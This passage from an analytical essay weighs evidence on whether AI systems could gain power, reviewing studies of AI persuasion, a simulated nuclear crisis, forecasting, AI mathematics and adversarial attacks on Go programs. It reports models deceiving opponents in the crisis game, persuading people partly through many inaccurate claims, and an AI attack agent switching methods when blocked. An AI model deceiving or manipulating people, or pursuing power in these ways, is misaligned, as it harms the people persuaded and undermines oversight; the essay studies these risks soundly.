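No AI system in these cases kept control of a network after the owners had found it and made a determined effort to remove it. Owners can usually disconnect a machine, but this may stop the service it provides. Haigh therefore advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems and still keep critical services running. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered attack. A department that pays people's benefits can keep its services offline for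 much less time than a shop can close its website.

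## How far can AI systems now persuade people and plan against opponents?

Persuasion and strategy are harder cases for the capability reply than hacking, because they depend on how people behave, while a network consists largely of machines. The impossibility critics hold that machines will never be good at dealing with people, and the 2025 edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book has a chapter titled "Why machines will not master social interaction".

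One of their examples is the length of a pause in conversation. As Fjelland retells it, the right length depends on the occasion, how emotional the moment is, the other person's social standing, or even whether he has just looked at his phone, so a speaker has to understand the whole situation to get it right. Their other example, answering a heckler, is harder still. The speaker has a second or two to answer a remark nobody expected, with a joke that suits the mood of the room.

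Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, expect machines to fail at conversation. They argue that people respond to each other out of their intentions and life experience, much of which they never put into words, so recordings of conversations leave out a lot of what a machine would have to learn. They also argue that conversation varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough recordings. They accept that narrow AI could be useful for dialogue in highly restricted contexts, but they think that talking to a machine would always feel static and lack the vivacity that comes from a real life.

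### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Over four experiments, 6,923 paid online participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

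| Human persuaders | Who they were | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

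The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved by 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

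The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The researchers therefore claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

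### More facts, not more understanding

The AI models seem to have won because they wrote more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of such claims strongly predicted persuasiveness.

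This experiment bears on Landgrebe and Smith's example of the pause. The restricted AI waited a random length of time before each reply, so its pauses had nothing to do with what the other person had just written. It still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, and participants rated it as more human-like than the unrestricted version. Pauses matter less in a text chat, where the other person may just be a slow typist. But even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine can work out the proper length of a pause, a machine could still change people's minds without that ability.

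An earlier and larger study also suggests that understanding people contributes little to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that seem to require more insight into people, appealing to their moral values and drawing out their own experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

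Human persuaders gained no more from such techniques. In the 2026 experiments, most of them said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Understanding may matter a great deal in persuasion but take longer than 14 minutes to have an effect.

A model's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 study, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Participants in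 the 2026 experiments were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false. So even if language models don't understand what they say, as Landgrebe and Smith argue, this would have been little disadvantage in these conversations.

Persuasive AI can also be cheap. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second program to choose the most promising of at least 12 replies from a small open model at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching that of a much larger commercial model.

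### What wears off, and what nobody tested

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

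Persuasion that fades can still serve some purposes. A political party that wins over a voter in March needs the effect to last until an election in October, but a fraudster needs it to last only until the victim signs a document that afternoon.

The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. Outside a survey, most people can close the window, and many won't spend fifteen minutes discussing policy with a stranger. None of the persuaders were experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople, and nobody spoke aloud or met face to face. The persuaders and participants didn't know each other, so the results don't show how an AI would compare with a trusted friend or family doctor.

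The experiments differ most from a real attempt at disempowerment in the decisions people made. Participants gave an opinion or chose whether to give away up to £1, and they decided alone. At a bank or ministry, several people usually have to approve an important step, and some of them have a duty to look for reasons to refuse. The participants didn't have to justify their decisions to colleagues, and no rival persuader argued the other side. The results show that AI is good at persuading individuals in writing, but an AI that needed an institution's cooperation would face kinds of resistance that these studies didn't measure.

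### Bluffing in a simulated nuclear crisis

Some of the best-known early work on machine strategy involved *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so any of them can break a promise. In 2021 researchers reported superhuman play in a version without communication. In 2022 Meta developed Cicero, a program that played the version with negotiation. Payne (2026) says in *AI Arms and Influence* that this kind of work showed impressive negotiating ability and a troubling tendency to deceive. But *Diplomacy* has fixed rules and a board that everyone can see, so it is closer to Go than to real politics.

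In a more open-ended test, Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced an action and privately chose the one it would actually take, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed this only to the side whose choice it had replaced.

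Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but once the conflict reached nuclear levels it often went further. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit it. However, the games' design encouraged such behaviour by asking every model for a public announcement and a separate private choice.

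GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline, and won six of its eight games with one. In one deadline game, it held back for 18 turns, often doing less than it had threatened. Gemini treated GPT-5.2's threats as empty and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

Landgrebe and Smith could fairly cite Gemini's mistake as an example of what they predict, because Gemini had learned a pattern from its opponent's past behaviour that failed when the situation changed. But people make this mistake too, and the winner, GPT-5.2, was also a machine. It benefited because Gemini relied too heavily on the pattern, whether or not it had planned the surprise from the beginning. A machine can beat people without predicting them perfectly if they predict it even less well.

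But the simulation gives little reason to think that machines could beat people at real strategy. All the players were AI models, so their scores don't show how they would do against a general or a foreign minister, and there were only 21 games. In an earlier comparison that Payne cites, language models were more aggressive than national security experts and couldn't properly account for differences between opponents.

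The scoring is another problem, because a model could win such a game by threatening more than its rival could bear. A real leader also has to avoid destroying what the dispute is about, and sometimes does best by giving something up. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating move any of them made was to return to the starting position. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices further.

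### Forecasting what people will do

A strategist also needs to predict what is likely to happen, and AIs have competed directly with people at this. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. One question was whether any American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

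These forecasters are mostly language models with added software that guides their research. They read the news much as people do, but far more of it. Some developers also let them practise on past events. They give the AI only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, adjust its instructions and run it again. A person who remembers the event can't practise this way. This is only a partial answer to the point that nobody can rehearse politics as AlphaGo rehearsed Go, because nobody in a replayed past reacts to what the forecaster does.

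The tournament is weaker evidence than it may appear. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the companies developing such systems, describes recent tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The article also cites a Forecasting Research Institute analysis, which found in July that the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test. It is therefore safer to conclude that the best systems match skilled forecasters than that they beat them. Preseen's co-founder also used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on a prediction market in seven months, but with so many people betting, a few will make very large gains by luck.

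Even if machines only match good human forecasters at anticipating political events, that is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, because neither the machines nor the forecasters have an adequate model of society.

Entrants in a forecasting tournament predict whether something will happen, but a strategist needs to predict what would happen if she did one thing instead of another. Tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about 2025 found AIs significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In 2026, experts at the institute still thought AI was behind the best human forecasters on such questions. Fjelland's point that correlations alone can't reveal causes applies here.

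Long-range forecasts are also hard to test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040. The estimate may be sensible, but nobody can score it for years. Tournaments mostly test forecasts over weeks or months, while a plan to gain lasting power might require forecasts much further ahead.

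For now, people use the forecasts to make their own decisions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, predicts likely regulatory developments for a large American firm and has worked for the British government. A good forecast can make a strategist more dangerous, but the AI that produced it hasn't had to choose an aim, hide it from opponents or change course when they responded.

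### Have the critics been refuted?

Landgrebe and Smith can say that none of this is the kind of social skill they had in mind. In 2019 they listed four things a machine would have to do in dialogue to give strong evidence of AGI:

1. keep up a convincing conversation of any length, without requiring the other person to make special allowances for it;
2. take part as a person would, and not merely react;
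3. speak;
4. see the other person, so that it could respond to gestures and facial expressions.

The AIs in the 2026 experiments only wrote text, couldn't see anyone and had to stop after ten exchanges. Landgrebe and Smith had demanded longer and richer conversations years before the experiments, so they didn't invent the demand to explain away the results.

Their expectation that talking to a machine would always feel static has proved less accurate. Participants in the fundraising experiment found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They may have been wrong about its empathy, but they still gave more money.

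The four conditions are also conditions for AGI, and people who make the capability reply don't claim that these systems are AGI. The strength of their reply depends on how much of the persuasion involved in taking power could happen in short written exchanges. An email may be enough to get an employee to approve a payment or open a file. Persuading army officers to risk prison for a cause would probably take months, and they would want to know whom they were dealing with. For the first kind of task, the experiments are strong evidence that a persuader doesn't need human understanding. Nobody has tested the second kind, so the critics could still be right about it.

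## How far can AI systems now do science?

Science matters more to the capability reply than hacking or persuasion does. An AI that invented a decisive technology might need few other skills, just as the only country with nuclear weapons would not need better diplomats than its rivals. Bostrom suggested that an AI that excelled at AI research, which is itself a science, could give itself the skills it lacked. Karnofsky's PASTA depends on this second possibility.

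The first possibility has a limit, because an AI inventor would need people or machines to build what it had designed, and would then have to keep control of it. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs didn't gain power over anyone by doing so. They needed a government to pay for the factories, and the government kept the bombs.

Research problems also test Landgrebe and Smith's claim that language models can respond only within what their training material contains. If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in that material, although the techniques for finding it might be.

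### Problems with and without known answers

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often determine which. Software can mechanically check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

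In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a mathematics test by the research institute Epoch AI. The problems in this tier are research-level, but the people who wrote them already knew the answers.

Epoch's other test uses problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. From the 652 still open, Bloom selected 68 for their difficulty and interest. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

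A computer can check the answers in both tests, so the drop from 97.6% to 3% is probably because the Erdős problems are much harder. Epoch also made the test harder by requiring models to write their proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled a different Erdős problem in 18 pages, but the Lean version of that proof took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the short proof could cite.

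Epoch also let Astra try again with larger budgets. Over all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, it solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once. It solved two of the five every time, and the other three in a third to a half of its attempts. It failed at most of the remaining problems two to five times each, so trying again helped with only a few.

The 3% figure was soon out of date. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

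### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs.

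A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without fully verifying them, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that about a third came with formal proofs. By the end of that month, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

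Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician tried to read the paper on a favourite problem of his and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Another, Hector Pasten, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model themselves. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem it can't solve.

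There is good reason to check claims that AI has solved open problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A year later, the dispute was about how many of several hundred new proofs were sound.

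### Three prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving any of seven famous problems. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them and part of another, and a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have solved a third.

The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and that another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned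 very little from the 166-page manuscript.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code and the manuscript do not contain the same proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The second problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists recruited by the company checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted the result. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But Woit, in *The Yang-Mills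 Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless further results come with it. If he is right, the prize question may still be open even if all the code is valid, so Lean can't settle the disagreement.

The third is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the organisation that develops Lean and the one that maintains its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

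Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of the proof's techniques does not work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that it "far outpaced me" near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that he warned his own account of them might make no sense.

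Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these results are like AlphaGo's. The rules of logic don't change, nobody is trying to stop the proof, and a valid proof stays valid. Their argument from complex systems doesn't apply to such a setting, so these results don't refute it. But the results count against their view that language models can't go beyond their training material. The answer that a model only recombines known techniques is no stronger here than it was for hacking.

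### From proofs to experiments

AlphaFold has been a powerful specialised system in biology for years. It learned from protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, and researchers can test its predictions by measuring more. Researchers decide which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions, so AlphaFold supports the capability reply only as an example of a very strong tool that people direct.

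Claims about general-purpose models are harder to assess. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is over how much Claude contributed to the discovery. Confirming that the enzymes work wouldn't settle this, whereas a Lean proof of an open problem is a new result no matter who helped with it.

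Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without language models. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without, or roughly four people compared with five if the groups were about equal in size. With so few successes, the trial can't show that AI made the novices worse, and it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

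The participants used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than the ones behind the mathematical results. As of October 2026, nobody seemed to have published a similar trial with newer models. The trial also tested how much models help beginners, which is closer to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than to CB-2 or to the invention of a decisive technology. An experienced scientist might get much more out of the same model, because she would notice when its advice was wrong.

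Laboratory work is probably harder for AI partly because each failed attempt takes longer. A model can try and abandon thousands of proofs in a day, but an experiment on growing cells takes as long as the cells take to grow. A disappointing result may also be hard to interpret, because the idea could be wrong, somebody could have made a mistake, or a sample could have been contaminated. Better reasoning would help distinguish these causes, but it wouldn't shorten the time the cells need to grow.

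### AI that does AI research

If AI systems could improve AI without help, their weaknesses in biology or persuasion might be temporary. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, and a Claude model may overstate Claude's contribution.

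Even an accurate share would not show how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and METR's estimate of about 1.9 for Anthropic suggests that it is. It could also be lower, if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

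In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

Two cases are a small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach to the agents'. Academic reviewers also reject much human research. Still, the agents wrote code and ran experiments competently but failed to produce results that experts on the question would accept.

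Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) argue that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining. In a simple model, each improvement in AI leads, without any other help, to a further improvement *r* times as large. An initial improvement of size 1 then produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the total comes to 2, so the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies out. The feedback is self-sustaining if *r* is 1 or more, because the total then grows without limit.

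AI can therefore speed up AI research considerably while *r* stays below 1. Progress would continue only because people kept supplying new chips, money and ideas. If they withdrew that support, an AI could not count on building the skills it lacked. But *r* could change, and nobody can infer its value from the share of work that Claude leads.

### Who chooses the question?

AI systems do best at science when people can check an answer without relying on an expert's opinion. The program Lean can check mathematical proofs, and researchers can compare predicted protein shapes with laboratory measurements. Part of the reason is probably how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program can score a proof far more easily than a research proposal.

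People have mostly chosen the questions that AI systems work on. Bloom picked the 68 Erdős problems, and Alpöge decided to work on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that two researchers, one of them Alpöge, had solved a related problem, so human experts had in effect shown the company which famous problem was ready to be solved.

The October manuscripts may be an exception. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, the model may have some ability to judge which problems are worth studying, or OpenAI's staff may have picked the good questions from a great many that it generated.

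The weakness in judgment is roughly what Dreyfus would have expected, because a scientist's sense of which question is worth a year's work is tacit knowledge. It also fits Landgrebe and Smith's argument, since no fixed set of past cases determines which new question will matter.

But the evidence supports them only about the present. A few failures in 2026 can't establish their claim that machines can never acquire such judgment, especially when more kinds of work are becoming checkable. In September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By November they needed 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. As ordinary arguments become easier to put into Lean, a model can practise on more of mathematics without a human judge.

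A dangerous AI might not need to be good at choosing research questions. It takes no special insight to see that faster chips, better AI or a new weapon would bring power, and if an AI didn't recognize this, a person could tell it what to work on. The critics' point is stronger once something has been invented. A proof checker like Lean can't determine whether a design that worked in a simulation will work in a real factory or against an enemy who has had time to prepare, so somebody has to judge that.

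## Are the dangerous systems narrow, or broad but unlike us?

People who make the capability reply can have two kinds of machine in mind. In the narrow version, a machine such as Bostrom's molecule-designing AI takes power with one or two skills far above human level and can do little else. In the broad version, the machine can do a great many things, but its strengths and weaknesses are very unlike a person's. Simon's machine, which outdoes us at a wide range of tasks, is an example of the broad version.

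The critics can answer the narrow version by saying that a specialist would be helpless as soon as its opponents did something unusual. If the system is broad, they can say that a machine with so many abilities would be an AGI, and that AGI is impossible. This second answer matters more, because the evidence so far supports the broad version much better than the narrow one.

### Specialists far above human level

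The grading scheme from Google DeepMind offers a way to place both kinds of machine. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, measure performance by comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill, and generality by the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They placed the systems of 2023 roughly like this:

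| Level | Compared with skilled adults | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least as good as the median | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | In the top 10% | Grammarly, image generators | None |
| Exceptional (formerly "virtuoso") | In the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
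| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Narrow systems had reached the top of the scale while general systems were still at the bottom, which is good evidence that a machine can be extremely skilled without being broad. But AlphaZero, Stockfish and AlphaFold could not gain power by themselves, because the first two play board games and AlphaFold is a tool that researchers direct.

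The narrow version requires a specialist this good at hacking, persuasion or strategy, which are harder to separate from other skills. For example, to take over the simulated company in AISI's Zero Energy test, a model had to form hypotheses, design experiments and build its own tools, so a program that could do only one of these would have failed.

The grid has only two columns, although systems can be more or less broad. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose levels of generality for AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes five such levels, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. It also reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that Morris's group treats generality as all or nothing. A scale with several levels suits the capability reply better, because a dangerous machine might be far broader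 than AlphaGo and still lack many human abilities.

### Could many narrow services add up?

A defender of the narrow version could try combining specialists. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of very advanced AI usually picture a mind inside a rational agent with goals of its own, and he proposes thinking of "comprehensive AI services" instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition includes translating a contract by noon but not making a company as rich as possible for as long as it exists.

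In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler explains that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. He chose a different word because people who say "AGI" usually mean an agent. He sees agents as among the useful products that AI technology can supply, but he doesn't see the technology as a whole as an agent. He also argues that this is the short path to superintelligence. Automation would come in small steps, but *Reframing superintelligence* describes it as "potentially thorough".

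Drexler's proposal shows that breadth doesn't have to come from a single program. It gives the narrow version only limited support, because a comprehensive set of services would not be narrow as a whole. If the set coped with the human world about as well as people do, it would be an AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, and they would say that nobody can build it.

A smaller set of services avoids this objection, but somebody or something still has to decide which service to use, notice that a plan has failed and choose another. If people do this, they hold the power, although they may use it badly. If a program does it, that program has to know a fair amount about what all the others do, so it can't be very narrow. Engineers could avoid needing such a program by fixing the arrangement in advance, as in Carlsmith's imaginary company. That would work only until something happened that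 the engineers hadn't planned for, and people who were resisting would try to make such things happen.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Specialists can also be less secure in their own domain than their records suggest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. This one, called an adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games, so it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes rather than to play good Go. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's internal values.

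The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game. They blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. When they let KataGo search so deeply that a move could take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

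The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method from the game records and, playing online without help from a program, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Other people have since used the same kind of attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

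One might expect programmers to fix a flaw like this easily, since people can explain to a novice how to defend the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- *Practice on examples.* KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained one won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply.
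- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. A new adversary then beat the final version in 81% of games, although its training took less than 5% as much computing as KataGo's. It won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much. The adversary from the last round had taken more computing to train, and won 42% even against a very deep search.
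- *A different kind of network.* The researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that KataGo doesn't use. It reached roughly the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

All three programs remained vulnerable to some form of the ring attack. Slight changes to the ring, which make little difference to a human player, were enough to fool them again. The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack, and defending against any fixed attack took little, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

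This kind of brittleness matters when people fight back because they don't choose situations at random. A program's win rate depends on how often its usual opponents happen to expose a weakness, but someone determined to beat it can look for the weakness and then use it every time. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a small average error in training guarantees nothing once the cases change, and an opponent can change them on purpose. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before them.

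A specialist also has no other skill to turn to when its own fails. A program that only plays Go can't save a lost position by persuading its opponent to resign or by breaking into the tournament's computer. If a machine had gained power through a single skill, people would have good reason to study that skill for weaknesses, and finding one they could reliably exploit could be enough to defeat it.

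The comparison with Go has limits. The adversary played a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. People resisting a machine would usually have far fewer chances to find a weakness, unless they had their own copy to practise on, and the machine's weaknesses might change while they searched. A narrow system that needed to succeed only once, for example in designing a weapon, might finish before anyone found its weakness. Broad systems can be brittle too. Tseng and colleagues mention that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. But a broad system can switch to another method, as the agent that attacked a European telecommunications company did when security software blocked it.

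### Abilities that come together

The systems that have done best at hacking, persuasion and science are mostly general-purpose models, not separate systems built for each task. Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money for charity than professional canvassers and completed, on average, half the steps of an attack on AISI's simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra broke into the much harder Zero Energy network and also solved open problems in mathematics.

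AI models that rank highly on one test tend to rank highly on others. Epoch AI compared many models' rankings across pairs of tests and found a typical rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in exactly the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was nearly as high between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between tests of the same kind.

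Some of this agreement arises only because the models came out in different years. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at almost anything, so two tests that both include models from across those years will rank them similarly, whatever the tests measure.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension, labeled general capability, accounts for about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The next largest dimension is barely distinguishable from chance. It separates Claude models from 2024 and 2025 from other models, because these Claude models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

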